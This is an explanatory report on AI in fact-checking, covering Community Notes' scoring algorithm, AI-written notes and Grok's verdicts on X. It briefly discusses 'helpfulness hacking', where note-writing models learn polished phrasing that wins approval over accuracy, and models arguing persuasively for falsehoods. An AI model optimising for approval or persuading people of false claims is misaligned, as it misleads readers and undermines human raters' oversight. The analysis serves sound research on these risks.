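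The 15.3-point fall compares the end of the last session with the end of the first, when participants had already used the AI once. An article by MIT Media Lab wrongly describes it as a fall from their performance before the study began. The start of each session is a better test of lasting skill, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Performance at the start of sessions fell less than half as much, and that fall could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that people did not improve, but only weak evidence that they lost a skill.

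### Other explanations for the fall

Everyone in the study used the AI. Without a group that judged the same items over the same four weeks with no AI, the study can't show how much accuracy would have fallen anyway. Trattner (2026) makes this objection in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge the gap themselves.

The unaided items came at the end of a session of about 40 minutes, and Rani and colleagues accept that fatigue may have contributed to the decline. But fatigue should have lowered scores in the first session too, so to explain the decline on its own, it would have to get worse from one session to the next. That could have happened if people became bored with repeating the same task.

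The items could also have become harder. Trattner points out that a change in scores between different sets of items measures a loss of skill only if the sets are known to be equally difficult. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points every two weeks, but hardly changed on real ones. People may have become less vigilant about fakes, as Rani and colleagues suggest, but a few more convincing fakes in the later sessions would produce the same pattern.

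The choice of items also made the chatbot look better than it was. Rani and colleagues started with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot had misjudged. This avoided misleading participants, but the 21-point gain therefore comes from items the chatbot was known to get right. In ordinary use, its mistakes would reduce the gain.

Expressions of agreement with the AI rose from about 21% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. This could mean that people became less independent, or that they correctly learned that this AI was nearly always right.

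People did not reliably judge what they had learned. About a quarter of participants began sceptical of the AI but came to feel it was teaching them to spot fakes, although the group's unaided scores did not improve.

### Telling and asking

Rani and colleagues also compared conversations and found that when the chatbot asked guided questions, such as what in a picture looked suspicious, participants tended to be better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29) but slightly worse while the AI was helping them (−0.18). People whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to score lower at the beginning of sessions (−0.31). Danry, one of the researchers, told MIT Media Lab that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn.

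That may be right, but these correlations can't establish it. The researchers didn't randomly assign participants to a chatbot that asked questions or one that gave answers. The chatbot responded to what each person wrote, so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have prompted it to ask more questions. The researchers also correlated up to 21 conversational strategies with three measures of accuracy. With about 60 comparisons, around three would pass the usual significance test by chance alone, and the 0.29 correlation only just passed it.

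Trattner describes a randomised test of a similar idea, in which 552 American adults practised on ten health claims in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's answer first, another had to look at evidence and make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, and the third used sources without AI. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims with evidence but without the AI.

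Seeing the evidence first did not lead to better judgments later than seeing the answer first. The estimated odds of a correct later judgment were about 21% lower with the evidence first, though this difference just missed statistical significance. A chatbot that asks a series of guided questions could still do better, since answering questions is different from looking at evidence. But making people work harder before they see an answer doesn't guarantee that they learn more.

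### Short-term effects and lasting ones

Experiments on other tasks show that AI help can lower unaided performance, at least for a few minutes. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans, randomly gave some of them an AI assistant while they solved problems, then removed it without warning. Unlike the month-long news study, these experiments had control groups that never used the AI. The table shows the share of the final three problems that people solved alone.

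| Task | After using AI | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved very few practice problems, but weaker participants who had the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before giving them the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

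Part of the problem was that people gave up. In the reading experiment, those who had used the AI skipped 8% of the final problems, compared with 1% in the control group. In the second fractions experiment, the people who did worst said they had mostly asked the AI for answers, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. This comparison doesn't show causation either, because people chose how to use the AI.

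These results offer another explanation for the news study. People may put in less effort just after a chatbot has done the work for them, then recover before the next session. That would lower scores much more at the end of a session than at the start, as Rani and colleagues found. It would not explain why the end-of-session scores kept falling across sessions, unless the drop in effort grew with use. Liu and colleagues tested people only within minutes of removing the AI, so their experiments can't show whether repeated use causes lasting harm.

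Evidence from longer use is harder to interpret. Trattner cites an observational study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found growths (adenomas) in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop. He also cites an experiment on a different decision-making task that found no loss of skill after AI help.

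Trattner proposes separating these possibilities for fact-checking by comparing people who practise with an AI to two other groups, one that practises without it and one that doesn't practise at all. Everyone would judge new claims alone a week or two later. Suppose both groups that practised scored 70%, while the group that didn't scored 60%. The AI users would then have learned as much as they would have from checking claims themselves, even if their scores dropped sharply whenever the AI was taken away.

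Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable, just as a calculator is useful even if it doesn't teach arithmetic. But people who use an AI to check facts need to be able to notice when it is wrong, which depends partly on their own knowledge. In Jones and colleagues' pooled conversations, a model arguing for a falsehood persuaded an estimated 82% of people who were 50% confident in the correct answer, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably harder to mislead. In the three student experiments, students who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to mislead.

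## Community Notes: crowd fact-checking with AI writers

People who ask a chatbot about a claim have to judge the answer alone, and they often accept wrong answers. On Community Notes, human raters review each correction before the public sees it. Since September 2025, AI programs have written some of these corrections, so the system also tests whether a crowd can catch an AI's mistakes.

### How a note reaches the public

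Contributors rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can add reasons, such as good sources or biased language. New contributors can only rate notes until their rating score reaches 5, after which they can also write them. The score rises when their ratings match the status that notes eventually receive (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2025). This encourages contributors to predict what others will decide, which isn't always the same as judging whether a note is true.

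The public sees only notes with the status "helpful". According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to become "helpful" and five to become "not helpful".

### The bridging algorithm

If X simply counted votes, whichever political side had more raters could decide which notes appear. The bridging algorithm instead tries to separate a note's helpfulness from how well it suits the people who happened to rate it. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula with which it predicts each rating:

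predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the general mean, which reflects how favourably people rate notes overall.
- i_u, the rater's leniency. Someone who calls almost every note helpful has a high value.
- i_n, the note's helpfulness score.
- f_u × f_n, the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint. The product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.

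The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It calculates the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who usually agree about notes end up with similar viewpoints. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), negative viewpoints in practice correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones to right-leaning patterns.

Whether a note appears depends mainly on its score, i_n, which excludes approval that the algorithm can explain by shared viewpoint. The cut-off is 0.4, according to a 2025 analysis by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

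In a simplified example, the general mean is 0.2, and every rater has a leniency of zero and a viewpoint of either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Twenty people rate each of two notes.

| | Left raters who call it helpful | Right raters who call it helpful | All raters | Helpfulness score | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.3 | No |
| Broadly acceptable note | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.5 | Yes |

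For the partisan note, the formula has to give 1 for left raters and 0 for right raters:

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0

Adding the equations gives i_n = 0.3, so the note's viewpoint, f_n, is −0.5. For the broadly acceptable note, the average rating is 0.7 on both sides, so its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness score is 0.5. The partisan note has more support, but most of it comes from people who share its viewpoint.

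Now suppose that 20 left raters all call a note helpful and nobody on the right has rated it. These ratings exceed the general mean by 0.8 points, which the formula could attribute to helpfulness, shared viewpoint or any mixture of the two. To determine the split, the algorithm penalises large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports a penalty weight of 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.03 for viewpoint. Both weights apply to the square of the value, so the total penalty is smallest when helpfulness accounts for 0.13 of the 0.8 points and viewpoint for 0.67. Even with unanimous approval from the left, the note therefore stays far below 0.4 until people who usually disagree with its supporters also rate it well.

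The real system estimates all of these numbers together from millions of ratings and also applies other rules. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the American think tank R Street Institute, describes a rule that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised.

### What notes written by people achieve

The best-known figure on accuracy, reported by Miller and colleagues, comes from Allen and colleagues, who found that 97% of the volunteer-written notes they examined on COVID-19 and its vaccines were entirely accurate. But good sources on vaccines are easy to find, so notes about a war or a breaking story could be less accurate.

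There is much more research on how notes affect the spread of posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, followed 40,074 posts from the spring of 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. A note became public on 6,753 of them (16.9%). To estimate how each of these posts would have spread without its note, the researchers built a synthetic control, which is a combination of posts whose proposed notes never became public, weighted to match the post's history up to the moment its note became public. The table shows the estimated effect after 48 hours.

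| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. The total fall in reposts is a quarter of the fall after the note, so about three quarters of the reposts these posts would have received without a note came before it. Notes also shortened the chains of people reposting from one another, by more than the drop in reposts alone would explain.

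A second group found a larger effect. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over time and assumes the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. In their later published version, notes reduced the subsequent spread of misleading posts by 61.2%, according to JLU Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*. Slaughter and colleagues consider parallel change a strong assumption and designed their method to avoid it.

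Their own comparison is also imperfect, because raters had approved notes on one set of posts and not on the other, so the posts without notes may have been less clearly false. X's own randomised test, which avoids this problem, found that notes reduced likes and reposts by 25% to 34% among individual users who saw a post. But a randomised test of individuals can't measure the knock-on effect, in which one person's decision not to repost keeps the post from that person's followers. The three results are therefore compatible, and all show that notes slow a post's spread.

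Some users also delete their posts because a note embarrasses or persuades them. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study in which notes increased the likelihood of deletion by 32%, while JLU Giessen reports an increase of 94.3%.

None of these figures measures belief, which is only weakly linked to sharing.

Drolsbach and colleagues compared trust in community notes with trust in generic misinformation flags. According to Miller and colleagues' summary of the study, people trusted the fact-checks more when they came as notes, because a note explains what is misleading about the particular post. A chatbot's written reply also gives an explanation, so the advantage may not depend on having a crowd.

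### Notes that never appear, or disappear

Most notes never reach the public. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs analysed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that 10.0% appeared on a post. Of those, 30.2% later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared, so about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed.

Notes disappear partly because making them public changes who rates them and how. After a note appeared, people with viewpoints similar to the writer's rated it more favourably, while people with opposing viewpoints rated it more negatively. Notes on health and politics, and on posts by influential accounts, were more likely to disappear. Some notes may have disappeared for good reason, because new raters can also spot real mistakes.

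In other cases, people organised against a note. An account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting the claim became public within about three hours. The account then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day the note lost its public status, Columbia Journalism Review reported. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

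The share of notes that appear has also fallen, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Indicator. This could discourage volunteers. Indicator compared writers whose first note scored just above the 0.4 cut-off for publication with those whose first note scored just below it, and found that getting published made people 5% more likely to write another. The effect is small, but the comparison is sound because notes on either side of the cut-off should be about equally good.

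### AI programs as note writers

X opened the system to AI because more writers could produce more notes, and produce them faster. A developer connects a program to X, receives posts on which users have asked for a note or questioned a claim, and submits notes for people to rate. Raters can see that an AI wrote the note.

Before a program's notes reach raters, its 50 most recent test notes have to pass three automatic checks. At least 95% must contain links that load, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. The third check uses a model to predict whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. After that, the program's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that become "helpful" minus the number that become "not helpful", divided by all of its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and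 20% allows 500, but neither the checks nor the limit depends on testing whether a note is true.

The number of AI notes grew quickly under these rules. R Street Institute counted 93 in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Indicator found that in the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes the public could see.

The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, comes from X's Community Notes team and wrote 52% of public notes in June. It first predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of Grok, one trained on past Community Notes data, then research the post and draft notes. Other models screen out drafts that people seem likely to dislike. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, which saves raters' time. Its notes made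 up 41% of all proposed notes but received only 22% of ratings.

Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of public notes was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before AI writers joined a year earlier. They describe AI writing as adding to human work. Among posts with a public note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people.

The 42% is weaker evidence of added coverage than it seems, because some people would probably have written a note if the AI had not written one first. A rough calculation suggests that AI has replaced some human notes. If the Community Writer still supplied 52% of public notes in September, when the total had grown to 186% of its old level, everyone else supplied the other 48%, which equals 89% of the old level. That 89% includes notes from other AI programs, so the number of public notes by people would have fallen by at least 11%.

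AI may not have caused that fall, because the share of notes shown publicly was already declining in 2025. R Street Institute also found that the number of notes people wrote stayed fairly steady between September 2025 and March 2026. But its data end before AI took over half of the public notes, so they can't show how volunteers responded to that.

AI notes have not solved the problem of delay either. In R Street Institute's data, the median time from writing a note to a verdict was about six hours for both AI and human notes, and a tenth of verdicts took about 45 hours or longer. An AI can write a note in minutes, but people still have to rate it. The Community Writer's notes do tend to come early. On posts where it and another writer both left a note standing, its note was first 60% of the time.

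### Comparing AI and human notes on the same posts

R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes across the whole platform became public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. This comparison is biased towards AI, because people may write about any post, including ones that hardly anyone sees, while AI writers work from lists of posts that other users have already questioned.

Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, one model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a note was needed and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer skipped 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and 6.9% because there was too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the AI and human notes together received 108,169 ratings from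 42,521 people.

On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, the advantage was about 10 points among left-leaning and centrist raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones.

Despite these ratings, only 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they noticed the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note. Earlier notes collect more ratings. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

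A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score, even if the ratings are just as good. The bridging algorithm includes a penalty that pulls every helpfulness score towards zero. The penalty's strength is fixed, while the evidence counteracting it grows with each rating. A good note with few ratings may therefore stay below 0.4.

To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. Slightly more of the AI notes would have become public (2.4% compared with 1.9%), but that difference could be due to chance. Both percentages are low because the recalculation discarded most of the ratings.

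Individual raters also show only a modest preference for AI notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. These results show that an AI writer can earn ratings as high as volunteers do, and perhaps slightly higher, but its advantage is smaller than the two-to-one gap across the platform suggests.

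AI writers are more prone than human writers to correcting posts that need no correction, which wastes raters' time. Raters said the note wasn't needed in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% of critical ratings of human notes. R Street Institute gives the example of a note that accurately placed a public figure at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location.

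### Notes that people and AI write together

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which combine an AI's research with what contributors know. An experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate the draft and suggest changes. Grok can then revise the note, and contributors rate the new version.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. About 40% of people's suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing anyone could check. Grok most often adopted criticism of sources (38% of such suggestions) and rarely adopted personal value judgments (1%).

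Later versions scored higher on average than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. The feedback probably helped, but some of the improvement may not be real. Drafts with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time even without important changes, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

1.8% of collaborative notes became public, compared with 14.1% of those written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. A lack of raters explains at least part of the gap. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, half the number a note effectively needs to become public. Each revision also starts collecting ratings from zero, so improving a note can delay its publication. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings over to the new version.

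Still, 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note, so the few collaborative notes that succeed may be on posts that would otherwise have none. These posts could also be harder to check, in which case the low success rate would understate how well the method works.

### Whether raters catch mistakes

People's helpfulness ratings alone determine whether an AI's note becomes public. A note can be true but unhelpful, like the one about the conference, or seem helpful but be false.

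Requiring agreement between opposing sides protects well against partisan errors. If a note wrongly accuses a Republican politician of lying, conservative raters have a reason to look for the mistake. But the requirement is a weak protection against errors that neither side has a reason to question, such as a wrong date for a flood video. Both sides may approve such a note because it sounds neutral and cites a respectable newspaper. The experiments on explanations suggest this could happen often, because people accepted many wrong answers that came with fluent reasons.

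The table shows how often raters chose each reason for their ratings of Li and Bakker's program, averaged over posts with both kinds of note.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Among favourable ratings: good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Among favourable ratings: unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Among critical ratings: argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Among critical ratings: missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
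| Among critical ratings: incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

AI notes did better on tone and sources, but raters who criticized them called them incorrect about as often as those who criticized human notes (the small difference could be due to chance). AI notes received fewer critical ratings overall, so they may still have contained fewer errors that raters noticed. The reasons raters gave are their opinions, which may be wrong.

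The AI's notes had the advantage of better sources. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who most often cited other posts on X. The outlets it cited also had better independent ratings for factual reporting. However, these ratings don't show whether the cited articles support the claims in the notes.

The risk may grow as developers train models on the ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues found, in a study of political persuasion, that training open-source models to choose the most persuasive replies made them slightly less accurate. The Community Writer includes a model trained on which notes people found helpful, and it could similarly learn that certain phrasing wins approval. Li and colleagues, whose co-authors include members of X's Community Notes team, call this danger "helpfulness hacking" and warn that a polished but misleading note could pass more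 easily than a plain and accurate one.

Li and colleagues argue that trust in the system comes from the people who evaluate notes, not from whoever writes them. As long as a varied group of people decides which notes appear, AI notes have to compete with human ones, and people can write about whatever the programs overlook or get wrong. Li and colleagues also propose giving raters AI assistants, one to attack a note and another to defend it. That might help, but when Si and colleagues showed people arguments for both sides of a claim, participants made fewer errors when the AI was wrong and more when it was right.

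For posts with pictures or video, the Community Writer also has a model that compares the note with screenshots of the post and of the pages the note cites, and rejects the note if they don't match. This is closer to a test of truth than anything in X's rules for AI writers. But Miller and colleagues evaluate the program by how many of its notes become "helpful", and don't report how many are accurate. The growing number of AI notes probably does show that people value them, as Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator, but people can also value inaccurate notes.

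Human raters stop some errors. In late 2025, an AI writer proposed a false note about footage of a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. Raters never approved it, but a screenshot of the draft spread, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. One case can't show how often raters stop false notes. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) also worry about accuracy, bias and transparency in these systems.

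To find out, researchers would need to know how often raters approve accurate notes and how often they approve wrong ones. Suppose AI programs propose 1,000 notes, of which 100 contain a serious error, and raters approve 15% of the accurate ones. The table shows how the quality of the public notes changes with the share of wrong notes that raters approve.

| Share of wrong notes that raters approve | Accurate notes that appear | Wrong notes that appear | Share of public notes that are wrong |
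|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 5 | 3.6% |
| 15% | 135 | 15 | 10% |
| 20% | 135 | 20 | 12.9% |

In the top row, raters remove most errors. In the middle row, they hide 85% of all notes without improving accuracy. In the bottom row, they make accuracy worse. Readers can't tell from X's figures on public notes which of these is happening, because the figures show only how many notes pass.

An audit could do so by asking professional fact-checkers to judge a random sample of AI and human notes, both public and hidden, without knowing who wrote them or how people rated them. They would check whether each note is true and whether its sources support it. The sample should cover politics and breaking news as well as health, and include notes that the Community Writer deleted. If 3% of public human notes and 6% of public AI notes were wrong, 1,000 of each would usually be enough to detect the difference.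 X already publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outside researchers could do much of this work.

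## Chatbots as fact-checkers on X, and what surveys say about trust

On X, raters review every Community Notes correction before the public sees it, but nobody reviews the chatbot replies that appear in threads. Because the questions and replies are public, researchers can study AI fact-checking on claims that people chose to ask about, which most experiments can't do.

### Who asks, and whose posts they question

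Renault and colleagues collected every English-language request for a fact-check that X users made to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. The 1,671,841 requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. The total has changed between versions of the study. Indicator reported almost 1.4 million from an earlier version, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites 1,555,275 from a September 2026 revision.

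Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to Rand's summary of the study. Users from both parties questioned Republicans' posts more often, and Republicans were about twice as likely to have a post questioned. Both bots, including Grok, also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. These ratings cover only posts that somebody chose to question, so they don't show how accurate each party's posts are in general. But earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and crowds found the same pattern, so it is probably not specific to these bots.

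Most people who tag Grok want something other than a fact-check. In the sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, Bobek and colleagues classified 17.8% as attempts to verify a claim and 36.6% as general requests for information. Much of the rest was debate, jokes and casual chat. The 17.8% is higher than the 7.6% above, probably because they covered all languages and a shorter period, and defined a fact-check differently.

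They also found that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, and 1.46% asked five times or more. If that is right, most users never ask Grok often enough to learn from experience how reliable it is. But these figures probably understate repeated use, because they come from a random sample of replies. If the sample captured a tenth of all replies, someone who had asked ten times would appear in it only once on average. The sample also covers only the first three months after X made Grok available in threads, when many people may just have been trying it out.

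Few other people see the answers. The median answer got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to notice them. Requests to verify a claim came a median of six hours after the post, when many people had probably already seen it.

### Half of the questioned posts may be true

Wack and Warren studied what people doubt using a 10% random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", 47,899 in all. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4% true.

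This estimate relies on Grok's own verdicts, but it would still be roughly right if Grok made a fair number of mistakes. If Grok judged 80% of true posts and 80% of false ones correctly, its errors would nearly cancel out, and the real share of true posts would be 52.3%. The estimate would be further off if Grok were much worse at recognising one kind than the other. To check Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a smaller sample. When it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

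An even split means that a chatbot has as many chances to reassure people about true posts as to warn them about false ones. Other fact-checkers rarely tell people that a claim is true. In a dataset of 39 professional organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". Wack and Warren's sample of Community Notes included 2,981 notes in which volunteers defended a post, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear, however well people rate them. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings compared with 50.0%).

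Some requests express no real doubt. A language model classified 24.4% of all requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, such as when a user tagged Grok to mock the post's author. Leaving these out changed the share of true posts only slightly, to 53.2%.

### How often the bots agree with people

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6%. On the remaining third they differed less sharply, such as when one said "true" and the other gave a less definite answer. If both bots judged the same claim, at least one was wrong in every opposite pair, so at least 6.8% of all their verdicts on these posts were wrong. The real figure must be higher, because the bots can also make the same mistake.

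The researchers then compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok matched the humans' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans matched one another 64.0% of the time.

It would be a mistake to read these figures as accuracy rates, because the humans can't all be right when they disagree. To see how much this matters, suppose every post has one correct verdict out of three (true, false or in between). Each fact-checker finds it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two fact-checkers agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

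agreement between humans = q² + (1 − q)² ÷ 2

An agreement of 64.0% gives a q of about 79%. Even a flawless bot would then match a human fact-checker only 79% of the time. For a bot that is right with probability b, the formula becomes:

agreement with a human = b × q + (1 − b) × (1 − q) ÷ 2

The table shows the results of both formulas for the 100 posts and for a sample of 188 posts from the revised study, as cited by Wack and Warren.

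| Sample and bot | Humans agree with each other | Bot agrees with humans | Implied accuracy of a human | Implied accuracy of the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 posts, Grok | 64.0% | 54.5% | 79% | 65% |
| 100 posts, Perplexity | 64.0% | 57.7% | 79% | 69% |
| 188 posts, Grok-3 | 59.3% | 57.9% | 75% | 73% |

Under these assumptions, the bots are more accurate than their agreement rates suggest, and in the larger sample Grok is nearly as accurate as a professional fact-checker. But the calculation overstates the bots' accuracy if they and the fact-checkers tend to misread the same posts, because shared mistakes also count as agreement.

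The model behind a bot can also do better than the bot. When Renault and colleagues queried Grok-4 directly through its developer interface, it agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The public bot may have run on an older model or used less computation for each reply.

Comparisons with Community Notes have a similar problem. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports from the same research that the bots judged 21% to 28% of posts true when community notes had labelled them misleading. But a post can be misleading without being false, for example if it presents an old photograph as new evidence for a real trend. Wack and Warren examined public notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37.4% of the notes did not dispute the central claim, but addressed framing,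 missing context or side details. If the same share applied to the 21% to 28%, the bots and the notes would really conflict on about 13% to 18% of the posts with notes.

### The first hours of a war

A chatbot can do badly when nobody yet knows the facts, and averages over many posts don't show this. DFRLab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, at the start of the war between Israel and Iran. Nearly 130,000 were about the war, and about half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

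An AI-generated video supposedly showing the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. Grok contradicted him, but users kept asking, and it replied 312 times. In 31% of its replies before a community note appeared on the post, Grok confirmed that the video showed damage at the airport. It sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. In other replies it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it cited text that wasn't in the video.

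At that rate, two people who each asked once would have had about a 43% chance of getting conflicting answers (2 × 31% × 69%). Neither would have known, because a single reply looks equally definite whether or not Grok would give the same answer again.

Grok's answers improved after the note appeared. It cited the note, which volunteers had written, 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some replies still treated the footage as real. AI programs now write about half of the public notes, so Grok may sometimes cite a note that another version of Grok drafted. In those cases, the raters would be the only independent check.

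Another fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it authentic and cited accurate reports of Iranian strikes from outlets including CBS News and CNN, but those reports were not evidence that the video was real. A reader who followed the citations would have found reliable journalism and might have trusted the verdict more.

Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently answered that it could not verify the rumour. DFRLab picked these cases because they were prominent, so the 31% figure does not estimate Grok's usual error rate. The cases show that Grok can withhold a verdict but doesn't reliably do so when it should.

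Grok continued to give false answers after 2025, when tens of thousands of users a day were asking it for fact-checks. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists errors about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. Mantzarlis advises against relying on Grok for a single fast-moving story or conflict image, but accepts that it may be right more often than wrong across many posts. People also ask for fact-checks most when the material is least reliable. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026) reports that manipulated content was far more plentiful and reached far more people in the war that began on 28 February 2026 than in earlier conflicts.

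### What tests of current accuracy measure

Published scores for AI fact-checking range from very poor to excellent, largely because the tests use different tasks. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used one of the hardest, requiring models from 2024 and early 2025 to match PolitiFact's six-point ratings exactly.

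The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, it combines how often a model was right when it gave that rating with the share of claims deserving the rating that it found. It then averages the results across the six ratings. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if all six were equally common. Standard models with no outside evidence scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center.

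The score is strict because rating a "Mostly False" claim "False" counts as just as wrong as rating it "True". DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even GPT-3 reached almost 70% accuracy when it only had to tell true from false.

Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact articles raised the best score to 0.90. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could succeed by finding the right summary and copying the verdict. That skill is useful for rumours that keep coming back, but the score does not show that a model can check a claim nobody has checked before.

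*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested newer models on facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. With web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 93.5% of open questions correctly, not counting those it declined to answer. Without search, it answered 23.3% correctly. These questions had short, settled answers that were easy to find, unlike many disputed claims on X.

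The remaining errors arose partly because Luna often didn't open the pages it found. In 53.6% of its searches, it opened none and answered from the snippets in the search results. For example, in August 2026 it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, citing the company's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. When Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six other set-ups identical search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened and cited a page.

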